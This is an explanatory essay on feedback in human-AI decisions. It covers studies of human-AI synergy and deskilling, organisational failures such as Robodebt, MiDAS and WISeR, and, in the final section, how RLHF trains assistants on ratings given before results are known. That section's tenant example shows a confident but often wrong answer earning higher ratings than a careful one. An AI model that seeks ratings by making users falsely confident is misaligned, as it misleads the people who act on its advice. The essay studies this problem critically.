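A person and an AI achieve synergy when they do better together than either would alone. Suppose a doctor reads 70% of scans correctly, a model 80%, and the doctor using the model 78%. The doctor has gained eight points, but synergy is negative because the model would have done better alone. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers calculate Hedges' g. They subtract the better of the two solo scores from the combined score, divide by the standard deviation of the scores, and apply a small correction for sample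 size. If the standard deviation in the example is 10 points, g is about −0.2.

Vaccaro and her co-authors had found negative synergy on average. Berger and his co-authors examined whether participants in these studies had much chance to learn. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in any of their conditions, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

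| Studies | Outcome feedback | Effect sizes | Hedges' g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All | Yes | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With AI explanations | No | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With AI explanations | Yes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

(A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the statistical model is right.)

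The clearest result is that people who got AI explanations without feedback did worse than the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better. With feedback, the estimates are positive, but their intervals include zero, so the person and the AI together may still do no better than the better of the two alone. The estimated difference between having feedback and not having it was 0.34 overall (−0.01 to 0.69) and 0.60 among studies with explanations (0 to 0.94). In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

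One possible reason is that feedback lets a person learn which explanations to believe. A radiologist might notice, for example, that the model tends to be wrong when it points to a shadow at the edge of the scan.

However, none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the reanalysis compares different studies. Researchers who give feedback may choose easier tasks, or tasks at which people start out better than the AI, and Vaccaro and her co-authors had already found positive synergy when people were better than the AI. Berger and his co-authors added each of the other factors from the original meta-analysis to their model in turn, and the direction of the effects stayed the same in all 12 versions, but this can't rule out a factor that nobody recorded. The 24 effect sizes with both feedback and explanations come from at most 10 studies, so one unusual study could have a large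 influence.

The reanalysis could also understate what people learn, because most studies report only average performance over the whole session, including the early cases, when participants have had little feedback. In three studies with data on individual cases, people gradually came to follow an AI that was better than they were, as long as they had informative signals.

Some experiments outside that collection varied feedback. In *Impact of model interpretability and outcome feedback on trust in AI* (2024), Ahn and colleagues found that outcome feedback affected trust more reliably than making the model interpretable, though neither improved people's performance much. Jones and colleagues extended this work from predictions to open-ended conversation, where an adviser can defend a wrong answer. They also varied the adviser's past accuracy and found that feedback can raise or lower reliance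 depending on that accuracy.

### Could participants have known better?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline argued in 2025 that conclusions about human bias in using AI advice are often too pessimistic. According to a summary of their argument by Berger and his co-authors, many experiments give participants too little information to identify the right answer. A wrong answer is poor evidence of bias if even a perfectly rational person couldn't have found the right one.

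This objection partly applies to the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Before meeting the adviser, each participant had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly, and felt sure about all four. The helpful adviser agreed with the two correct answers, and the unhelpful adviser agreed with the two incorrect ones. A participant without feedback would have seen only that the adviser, helpful or not, agreed with half of their answers.

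Agreement is normally a useful clue to whether an adviser is reliable. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human reliance on machine learning models when performance feedback is limited*, found that people without information about a model's performance relied on it more if it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. This works if their confident answers are usually right, but it can also lead them to trust a model that shares their mistakes. Jones and colleagues made agreement uninformative, which let them test whether people could judge an adviser by its arguments alone.

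In earlier research on advice, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to guess the dates of historical events. Participants could learn without feedback which advisers were good. For example, an adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 obviously doesn't know much history. But when there are only two answers to choose from and both are plausible, even a very bad adviser's answers can seem reasonable.

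Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also had good reason to defer, so it would be unfair to call them gullible. They got only about half the questions right on their own and would reasonably expect a language model to know more physics. The instructions warned them that the adviser "may not always be correct", which did little to prepare them for one that was always wrong.

But the objection doesn't affect the main finding of Experiment 3, because people were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. It also doesn't fully explain the behavior of people without feedback. Their greater resistance to false arguments shows that they had some evidence against the unhelpful adviser, but they didn't use it on the last question.

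### Learning when to trust the AI and learning the task

Someone who gets feedback while using an AI may learn how far to trust it, how to do the task, or both. Suppose a radiologist reads 70% of scans correctly and a model reads 85% correctly. If feedback teaches her only that the model is better, she can reach 85% by following it, but she will drop back to 70% without it. If she learns to read scans better, she keeps that improvement when the model is unavailable and may catch more of its mistakes when it is available.

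Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) studied how the two are connected in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*. They measured appropriate reliance in two parts. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Relative AI-reliance is how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. If the radiologist starts out right in 20 cases where the model is wrong, and keeps her answer in 15 of them, her relative self-reliance is 75%. Both measures require her to answer before she sees the advice.

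In one experiment, 100 people classified images with an AI that could illustrate its advice with past images. These examples helped people learn the task, and those who learned more were better at rejecting wrong advice. With enough learning, they also got better at recognising when to follow the AI. The experiment varied explanations, not feedback, but the example images had verified labels, so they contained some of the information that outcome feedback would provide.

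The AI's own advice is much less reliable to learn from. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of novices learning to diagnose cancer, points out that a learner who disagrees with an AI isn't necessarily wrong. Learners who treat its predictions as correct answers may copy its mistakes. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a 2025 study of medical training by Vicente and colleagues. The AI was accurate on most cases but consistently wrong on one kind. When trainees later worked without it, those who had used it got 26% of these cases wrong, while those who hadn't used it got 1% wrong. On new ambiguous cases, 76% of the first group's answers matched the AI's bias, compared with 39% in the other group.

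Cabitza and Vicente (2026) tested whether outcome feedback improves what people later do without the AI. In a simulated diagnostic task with 289 medical students, some got AI advice alone, some also saw how confident the AI was, and some learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. All then diagnosed 70 new cases without help. In 30 of these, the diagnosis depended on a criterion nobody had told them about. Herrera-Poyatos and co-authors report the share of correct answers in each group.

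| Type of case | Advice (70 students) | Advice and confidence (94) | Feedback (57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden criterion (30 cases) | 48% | 46% | 56% |
| Known criteria (40 cases) | 78% | 80% | 74% |
| All 70 cases | 65% | 66% | 66% |

On the hidden-criterion cases, students with feedback scored 7.8 percentage points higher than those with advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 15.1) and 9.6 points higher than those who saw advice plus the AI's confidence (3.1 to 16.1). Cabitza and Vicente interpret this as learning, but students could also have scored higher by answering "positive" more often, because that was the right answer in all 30 of these cases. The feedback group also got about 1.6 fewer of the other cases right than students with advice alone, which is consistent with that explanation. Since they got about 2.3 more of the hidden-criterion cases right, their net gain was less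 than one case out of 70.

The researchers also assigned students to groups by birth month rather than at random. Birth month probably has little to do with diagnostic skill, and adjusting for the students' scores on 10 earlier test cases hardly changed the result. Still, a causal conclusion depends on assuming that the groups were otherwise alike. Repeating the study with random assignment and both positive and negative hidden-criterion cases would resolve much of the doubt.

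Performing well with an AI doesn't guarantee learning. In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics classes, ordinary access to a chatbot raised practice scores by 0.14 on a normalised scale, and a version designed as a tutor raised them by 0.36. On an exam taken minutes later without the AI, the estimated effects were −0.05 and 0.00. People have often cited the −0.05 as evidence that chatbots harm learning, but Herrera-Poyatos and co-authors found that it doesn't hold up under statistical methods suited to the small number of classrooms. Still, neither version had a detectable benefit on the exam.

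### Why correct feedback may teach people little

People who do little of the thinking themselves can learn little about a task even when they receive accurate feedback. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) suggests that a very accurate assistant could therefore be a poor training aid. Suppose an assistant assesses a claim that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, when the only trial involved trained athletes. It correctly concludes that the evidence is insufficient, and an independent explanation confirms this. A user who copied the answer may remember only the verdict, while one who first checked whether the trial studied the right people has practised a test that also works on other claims.

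According to the theory, people check more when they think the assistant may be wrong, so an assistant that makes mistakes could teach them more than one that never does. Trattner proposes getting the same benefit from an accurate assistant by asking users a question that its verdict doesn't answer, such as which change to the trial would alter the conclusion. So far he has only simulated the theory.

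Experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), which Trattner summarises, are consistent with part of it. Participants judged the nutrients in meals. They learned from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation, and from a correct explanation shown after they answered. But when they answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation together, they learned no more than people who were told only whether their answers were right. This suggests the timing and content of the assistance can matter as much as the accuracy of the feedback.

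Future experiments could separate the two kinds of learning by varying what the feedback is about. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process") gave participants AI recommendations without feedback and found no learning in the group as a whole. It proposes comparing feedback on the true answer, feedback on the AI's accuracy, and feedback on both the AI's recommendation and the participant's first judgment.

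*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes how to measure such changes in a trial. Suppose doctors who have never used a model get 70% of cases right, and those using it for the first time get 76%. After a year of use they get 80%, but if the hospital then takes the model away, they get 67%. The immediate effect is 6 points, and the "habituation effect", the change that comes with repeated use, is another 4. The "skilling effect", the difference past use makes once the model is gone, is −3 points. A trial that compares only doctors who have the model with doctors who never had it would show the 10-point gain but not the loss of skill.

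Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people the model at random times and taking it away from others at random times, alongside groups who always or never have it, to estimate all of these. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm repeatedly. Researchers who also randomised outcome feedback in a trial with the recommended design could see whether the feedback improved reliance, unaided skill or both.

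### Slower and less certain feedback at work

A more serious objection to these experiments is that people at work rarely get immediate and certain feedback after every decision. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) gave its participants no feedback, arguing that professionals often get none or get it very late. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about their own results. Someone who takes an assistant's career advice may wait years for the outcome, and if they fail to get a job, the advice is only one of many possible reasons.

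On this view, the experiments without feedback may be closer to ordinary work than those with it. If so, their results are more worrying, but the success of feedback in the laboratory is also a poor guide to what a quarterly report or a chance conversation with a former patient would achieve. Jones and colleagues compared authoritative feedback on every answer with no feedback, so their results can't show what people do with feedback that is partial or doubtful.

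*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* examined whom people blame when results come late. After every game, players rated their trust in each of their AI advisers and described the situations in which each had advised them badly. The researchers then looked at the strategy each player chose in the next game. A study like this can detect when a player has blamed the wrong adviser because it records beliefs as well as actions. Experiments that reveal the right answer to every question don't need to check for misplaced blame.

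Real advisers are also much harder to tell apart. Four results are plenty to distinguish an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong. But suppose a doctor wants to know whether a model is right 90% or 80% of the time, and initially thinks the two equally likely. If the true figure is 90%, she would need about 80 cases with known outcomes, on average, before the evidence favoured it by 20 to 1. If she learns the outcome for only one patient in ten, she would need about 800 patients, even if the ones she learns about are typical of the rest.

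## How organisations keep results from those who decide

Some people can know for years that an organisation's system makes mistakes, while those who could correct it never hear about them, or hear but have no reason to act. For example, a person who is wrongly refused a benefit usually knows at once, but it is hard to get that knowledge to someone who can change the rule.

### Accountability sinks

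The economist Dan Davies named such arrangements "accountability sinks" in his book *The Unaccountability Machine*. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* retells one of his examples, in which a senior manager at a hotel company cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest arrives and the room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to reach the manager, who sees only that costs have fallen.

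Davies argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. Shouting at the clerk achieves nothing because the clerk can't hire cleaners, and the manager, who could hire them, doesn't hear the shouting.

Davies took much of his thinking from Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied cybernetics to companies and governments. Cybernetics is the study of how systems regulate themselves through feedback. Beer relied on W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. For example, a thermostat that can only switch a heater on and off cannot cool a hot room.

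No manager can respond to every event in a large organisation, so staff have to summarise. Ten thousand complaints become one figure in a monthly report, and the figure is the same whether the complaints are about slow replies or unlawful debts. Beer's remedy was the "algedonic" signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It is an alarm that goes directly to senior managers when something is badly wrong, bypassing the staff who would normally summarise it. Organisations with an accountability sink lack such an alarm.

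### Where the return path breaks

Staff who deal with the public often can't change the rules they apply. 250bpm's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a credit company whose cards had room for 24 characters. When employees noticed that some applicants had longer names, the business team decided to reject those applicants because there were so few of them. Nobody told the applicants why, so they couldn't complain about the real reason.

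Davies tells the story of 440 ground squirrels that arrived at Schiphol airport in 1999 without import papers. The airline KLM could neither forward them nor send them back, and the government ordered them destroyed, so staff put them in an industrial shredder. KLM later said the employees had made an "assessment mistake" in obeying. Davies replies that nobody can expect people to follow orders 99 times and then use their own judgment on the hundredth.

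Dividing work between units has a similar effect even when each unit does its job. One unit writes a rule, another applies it, and a third defends the decisions on appeal. The third unit learns the most about the rule's faults, but its job is to win or settle cases.

When an organisation outsources its software, the people who hear complaints work for a different organisation from the people who can change the software. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, describes a father who was living in a car with his young daughter in Texas in 2022. The state refused them benefits for which they qualified, and nobody he reached by telephone could explain why. Legal aid lawyers later traced the refusals to the state's automated eligibility system, which the consulting firm Deloitte had built. Officials who take such calls can't change the software, and the contractor that can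 may have no reason to look for wrong refusals unless its contract pays it to.

The incentive is worse if the contractor earns a share of the savings, because it is then paid for wrong refusals that nobody challenges. Medicare's WISeR programme, described below, pays contractors this way.

### Reasons that the software leaves out

Mandatory software can remove information before anyone makes a decision. In the United States, examiners who make the first decision on disability benefit claims must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which is a structured form, not AI. The examiner works through a five-step legal test on a series of screens, and the program turns the answers into the agency's official explanation, which judges read if the claimant appeals.

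Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that an agency's software limits what a court can review. Suppose the law allows an examiner to weigh a piece of evidence in two ways, but the software makes only one of them practical. The record then contains nothing about the other. A judge can't tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the option, and may uphold the decision. If so, the agency learns that its decisions survive review, even though the court never examined the disputed point.

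Talbert's evidence on eCAT is one software change, which stopped examiners from inadvertently using a particular rule to decide a claim. The agency changed the tool but not the regulation. This shows that a technical change can alter how every examiner applies the law. It doesn't show that claimants were worse off, and the change may well have prevented errors.

His stronger example is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which removed "release" from the recommendations that its risk assessment tool could make. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases. Talbert argues that such tools do more than organise decisions about individuals, as an agency might claim, because the examiner can't adjust the constraint when it doesn't fit the case. He wants agencies to disclose design features that limit reasoning, and to consult the public before making changes that substantially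 affect results. An agency could also add a box where examiners write what they couldn't enter elsewhere, but this would only help if somebody reads it.

### The case for rules that staff can't change

If airline gate staff could reassign seats as they liked, the angriest or most charming passengers would get the best ones. A fixed rule gives people the same answer however well they argue. It also protects staff from pressure. A benefits clerk whose cousin or local politician asks for a favour can truthfully say that they cannot change the decision.

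250bpm criticises accountability sinks but also credits formal processes with saving effort, preserving the lessons of past cases and preventing accidents, as a pilot's checklist does.

Protecting people from blame can improve feedback. In 1991 an air traffic controller in Los Angeles cleared a jet to land on a runway where another plane was waiting, and 35 people died. She told her supervisor what she believed had happened. Nobody punished her, and she later gave investigators a full account. 250bpm argues that punishing her would have improved safety less than fixing the radar, the lighting and the controllers' workload. Google's engineers likewise write reports on system failures that describe causes without accusing anyone.

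These are good arguments for limiting a clerk's discretion, but not for ignoring what the clerk hears. A clerk can apply a rule to everyone and still report that it produces absurd results. Uniform rules make such reports more useful, because several complaints about one rule probably point to the same fault, while complaints about different clerks' judgments may have unrelated causes. A mistake in a uniform rule also affects everybody it covers, so it is more important that someone receives the reports.

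### Appeals as filtered feedback

Many organisations treat appeals as their main check on refusals. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applications, 100 applicants appeal, and the appeal body overturns 80 of those refusals. The share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if the 900 that nobody appealed were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong, and the appeals alone can't narrow this range.

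A single estimate of how many refusals were wrong requires an assumption about the people who didn't appeal. If, as a guess, their refusals were wrong half as often as the appealed ones, 40% of the 900 were wrong, or 360. Adding the 80 successful appeals gives 440, which is 44% of all 1,000 refusals. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the true share lower. But people who are ill, short of time or confused by the letter may give up however strong their case is.

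The health-policy organisation KFF found similar proportions in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of US Medicare. In 2023 insurers fully or partly refused about 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. If every reversed refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right, the share of wrong refusals could have been anywhere from about 10% to 98%, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

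Even these ranges are based on the assumption that the appeal body is always right and that a reversal means the first decision was a mistake. But an applicant may win by sending a document the first official never had. The official might then have been right on the evidence available, although the agency could still ask why it hadn't requested the document.

Trends in appeals can mislead too. Suppose the agency again makes 440 wrong refusals in 1,000 next year, but explains the right to appeal more clearly, so 200 people appeal and 140 win. The number of reversals has risen by 75%, while the success rate of appeals has fallen from 80% to 70%. Although the decisions are no better or worse than before, a manager could cite the rise in reversals as proof that they are getting worse, or the lower success rate as proof that they are improving.

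Appeals are also one-sided, because nobody appeals an approval they didn't deserve. An agency that learned only from appeals would become too lenient, although in practice pressure on its budget usually makes it stricter.

The four cases below are all public programmes, and only WISeR clearly uses AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme did simple arithmetic, and Michigan's MiDAS followed preset rules. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a tool that searches and summarises records.

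### Robodebt

Robodebt looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared this fortnightly average with the income the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost the job and spent the second half on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The average was A$1,000, so the student seemed to have hidden that much in every fortnight on benefits. People who couldn't disprove such a discrepancy, or didn't reply, were given a debt.

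*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) describes Robodebt, an automated welfare debt scheme, as little more than an existing check with the human investigators removed. Those investigators had raised about 20,000 debts a year, and the automated scheme raised that many in a week. It produced 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

In December 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme later found that the proposal ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

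The department that ran the scheme then piloted it on 2,600 people. About 60% didn't respond, far more than the department had assumed, and people who didn't respond couldn't correct the average. Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for the department's secretary, its most senior official, but a manager stopped it. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) gives the Commission's two possible explanations. Either the secretary heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or staff were afraid to deliver bad news.

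Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016, and then went to more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to the secretary, who failed to engage with her concerns, the Commission found. By then the press was attacking the scheme. The department had reported that about 80% of its recent letters ended in a debt. That figure showed only how often letters led to debts, not whether the debts were correct. Many of them could themselves rest on averaging, so the remaining 20%, which critics called an error rate, was too low an estimate of the errors.

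People who disputed a debt could eventually go to a tribunal. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions questioning the use of averaging and about 114 accepting it. Carney, a law professor who was then also a tribunal member, wrote one of the 431 in March 2017, holding that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish first-tier decisions.

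The department's lawyers read the tribunal's decisions against averaging, looking for legal errors that would justify a challenge, and found none. That gave the department good reason to stop averaging, but it continued on the grounds that some tribunal members still accepted the method. Challenging a decision would usually have led to a published ruling. In May 2018 someone advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The Commission found that nobody had told the secretary responsible for applying social security law about the adverse decisions.

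The official who ran internal reviews hadn't read Carney's ruling either. She told the Commission that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and that a branch of 400 people couldn't read them all (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). That is fewer than three decisions a month per person. The branch had other work, but the department needed only a few people to read the decisions and report any that questioned the scheme itself.

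An outside investigation also failed. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was lawful. The Royal Commission later found that two departments had acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The other four, including the secretary to whom Taylor wrote, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

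Deception therefore explains part of the failure, but much of it could have happened without deception. The 431 adverse decisions amounted to about 0.05% of the false debts, and each tribunal hearing concerned one person. The department hadn't marked which debts came from averaging, so to count the tribunal cases for the Royal Commission, staff had to search files by hand for suspiciously steady runs of income. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the method were unlawful.

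### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. The system decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. The state could demand penalties of four times the amount in question and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The judges who heard appeals were among the first to see what was going wrong. Government Technology reports that their decisions and internal records pointed to problems with the data. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the state auditor found judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that didn't involve fraud. A lawyer complained of travelling to fraud hearings with clients who had taken time off work, then finding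 that the case had been dismissed. A dismissal helps the claimant, but it may leave no ruling on how the accusation came about.

In autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would start checking the system's findings. By then MiDAS looked successful in one respect, because its penalties had brought in money. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from the Michigan business association SBAM, reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. Wrongful penalties that people paid added to the fund just as justified ones did.

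The extent of the errors became clear when the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency went back over its fraud cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a review published in December 2016 found 93% of the computer system's fraud findings were wrong. Some later accounts, including The Contrarian's, credit this figure to an audit. The agency then re-examined about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015. It announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that by May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year.

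The rate may be lower because staff had some part in the later cases, though the groups could also have differed in other ways. Even so, nearly half of the later cases were wrong, so having a human somewhere in the process wasn't enough.

### Automated Decision Support

The US Department of Veterans Affairs pays compensation for injuries and illnesses connected with military service. In December 2021 it introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that gathers a veteran's medical records, searches them for keywords and data, and writes a summary. If the evidence looks insufficient, the tool orders a medical examination. A human rater then uses the summary to decide the claim.

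The Beam, an Arizona State University newsroom, investigated the tool in a report carried by KSL. The department counted over 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021 and over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. The share of claims that senior reviewers sent back rose from about 23% to 35%.

The department denies that the tool causes errors. It says reviewers find more mistakes because requests for these reviews quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. Four times 66,000 is 264,000, so the extra reviews could account for most of the increase in the total. They don't by themselves explain why reviewers send back a larger share of claims, but other changes could, such as stricter reviewers or a change in which veterans ask for a review.

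An official told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy was improving and had reached nearly 94%. Her figure came from a sample of approvals and refusals, with each medical condition scored separately. It is compatible with the 35%, which covers only decisions that veterans chose to challenge.

Employees at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often misses details in documents. In a 2025 case, an appeal judge found that the automated summary differed significantly from the records of a veteran whose asthma claim the department had refused without an examination. These reports show that the tool makes mistakes, but not whether it makes more than the people who did the work before.

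The department says there is no evidence against the tool, but its published figures couldn't provide any. It counts these errors only when a veteran appeals, and it doesn't separate automated mistakes from human ones. It could get better evidence fairly easily, because the tool covers only some medical conditions and the department has added them gradually. If the share of claims sent back rose for each condition after the department started using the tool for it, but not for conditions that staff still handled alone, the tool would be the likely cause. The department should make this comparison soon, because it plans to use the tool for 90% of claims by the end of 2027, and staff may then handle too few conditions alone for a comparison.

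### WISeR

In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, began a trial called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). In six states, private companies use AI to assess requests for 13 kinds of treatment. According to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, Medicare's administrators maintain that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay.

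The companies can earn as much as 20% of the spending they prevent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. The foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained about 1,000 pages of records by suing the government. The records show that a company gets nothing for a refusal reversed on appeal, and that poor scores for accuracy and timeliness reduce its payments by only 5–10%.

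The earlier example shows why this may not be enough. Suppose each of the 1,000 refused treatments would have cost $1,000, and the company keeps $200 of each saving. It loses the payment for the 80 refusals reversed on appeal and earns $184,000 for the rest, or $165,600 after a 10% deduction for poor quality. If 440 refusals were wrong and the company had approved those treatments instead, it would have earned only $112,000, so careless refusals would have brought in an extra $53,600. The payment rules would therefore reward a company with a 44% error rate, though that figure should not be taken as WISeR's actual rate.

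Medicare's administrators heard about problems early. A month before the launch, Innovaccer, one of the companies, warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. The administrators wouldn't postpone the start, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready. Status reports then showed that companies were missing the 72-hour reply target, in one case by nearly 12 weeks. Medical staff reported that patients were waiting in severe pain.

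Some of this news led the administrators to make one company, Virtix, submit a plan to correct its performance. Virtix had refused more requests than it approved, but that doesn't prove the refusals were wrong, especially as Medicare had chosen treatments it considered prone to waste. The records EFF describes are much more informative about delays than about whether patients needed the treatment. To find that out, independent doctors would have to examine a sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

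### Sending reversals back

An organisation can start by telling the original decision-maker about each reversal, with the reason and whether it depended on new evidence. Officials also need to hear about refusals that the appeal body upheld, because otherwise they will conclude that all the disputed refusals were wrong. Even with the complete appeal results, the officials in the example could conclude that 80% of their refusals are wrong, when the true figure might be 44%.

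When a decision made by software is reversed, news of the reversal has to reach whoever can change the software. Reversals are also more useful grouped by the rule involved than sent one at a time. If the Australian department had marked every debt that relied on averaging, a simple count would have shown that the tribunal kept questioning the same method.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended systems to alert senior officials to important tribunal decisions, and better ways for front-line staff to report problems. Australia has since replaced the tribunal. The new one must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, its president must tell ministers and agencies about recurring faults, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal, is confident that these measures together would stop another Robodebt.

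Carney is less sure. He agrees that the reforms help individuals and that the tribunal identified its first recurring fault quickly. But the council that received the referral declined to investigate. An agency has three months to report what it has done about such a fault, and nothing guarantees that the agency will correct it. At 20,000 a week, Robodebt would have produced another 260,000 debts in those three months.

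### Checking refusals that nobody appealed

Random checks can estimate how often unappealed decisions are wrong. If the agency in the example re-examines a random 100 of the 900 refusals that nobody appealed and finds 40 wrong, it can estimate the error rate among the 900 at 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points. This narrows the estimate for all 1,000 refusals from 8–98% to roughly 35–53%.

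Unlike a lender, the agency doesn't have to approve anyone as an experiment, because whether a person qualified for a benefit is usually a fact it can still check. It can also pay the people it finds were wrongly refused.

Severe problems show up even in very small samples. Suppose Michigan had checked 20 of the computer's fraud findings at random in the first month. If the eventual error rate of 93% already applied, about 19 of the 20 would have been wrong.

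However, the reviewer must look beyond the file, obtaining payslips or the original medical records and sometimes telephoning the applicant. Someone who checked only whether Robodebt had calculated an average correctly would have approved nearly every debt, and someone who reads only a summary can't tell that it omits a medical record. Gathering this evidence makes each check slower and more expensive. It also helps if the reviewer doesn't know the first decision and belongs to a unit whose budget doesn't depend on the savings.

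### Giving someone the power to stop the system

Finding errors achieves little if nobody who hears about them can act. An organisation can give a named person the authority to suspend an automated system. It can also decide in advance what will trigger a suspension, such as a random check finding that more than one in five refusals were wrong, which makes it harder for managers to explain the result away. The person with this authority should get the results directly, as with Beer's alarm, and shouldn't answer to a manager who has promised savings from the system.

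Stopping can also do harm. If Veterans Affairs switched off its tool, veterans with good claims might wait longer for their money. A partial stop is often better. The agency can keep issuing automatic approvals but have a person decide every case the system would refuse. Innovaccer did a crude version of this when it approved everything until its software worked. Any cost of unnecessary treatment fell mainly on Medicare, rather than on patients who needed care.

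Organisations should also set a condition for restarting a paused system. The Australian department paused parts of Robodebt in early 2017 and made the system easier to use during the pause, but it didn't fix the income averaging. The scheme resumed after the Ombudsman's report and ran for more than two years.

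## AI assistants trained on ratings given before the results are known

Australia's welfare department and Michigan's unemployment agency had evidence of their errors and didn't use it. The developer of an AI assistant usually has no such evidence about the assistant's advice. Instead, it has ratings, which people mostly give before they act on the advice.

### How ratings become training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer starts with a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. A common formula is

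P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If answer A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Some raters are paid annotators, who will never follow the advice. Others are users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in the middle of a conversation. Whether the advice worked doesn't enter the calculation at any stage. Developers now also train on other material, such as written principles for the model's behaviour, but human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) in *Who's in Charge?*

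### Expected and realised benefit

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether she can end her lease early without a penalty. Leaving would save her $1,000 if the lease allows this and cost her $2,000 if it doesn't. Only 40% of leases like hers allow it, and the assistant hasn't seen hers. A confident assistant tells her she can leave without a penalty, so she becomes 95% sure and gives notice. A careful one tells her that most such leases don't allow it, and she stays.

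Let b be the tenant's belief after she reads the answer, d her decision, and U(s, d) the benefit of that decision if the facts are s. An immediate rating reflects the benefit she expects:

R_expected = E[U(s, d)], with s drawn from b.

A reward based on results would use the actual facts, s\*:

R_realised = U(s\*, d).

| Answer | Decision | Expected benefit | Average realised benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
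| Confident | Leaves | 0.95 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $2,000 = $850 | 0.4 × $1,000 − 0.6 × $2,000 = −$800 |
| Careful | Stays | $0 | $0 |

The confident answer is wrong for 60 tenants in every 100, but all 100 would rate it above the careful one. The $1,650 gap between its expected and realised benefit comes entirely from the tenant's false confidence. If the answer had left her believing her chance was 40%, the two figures would be the same. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards a model for making people too optimistic as well as for helping them.

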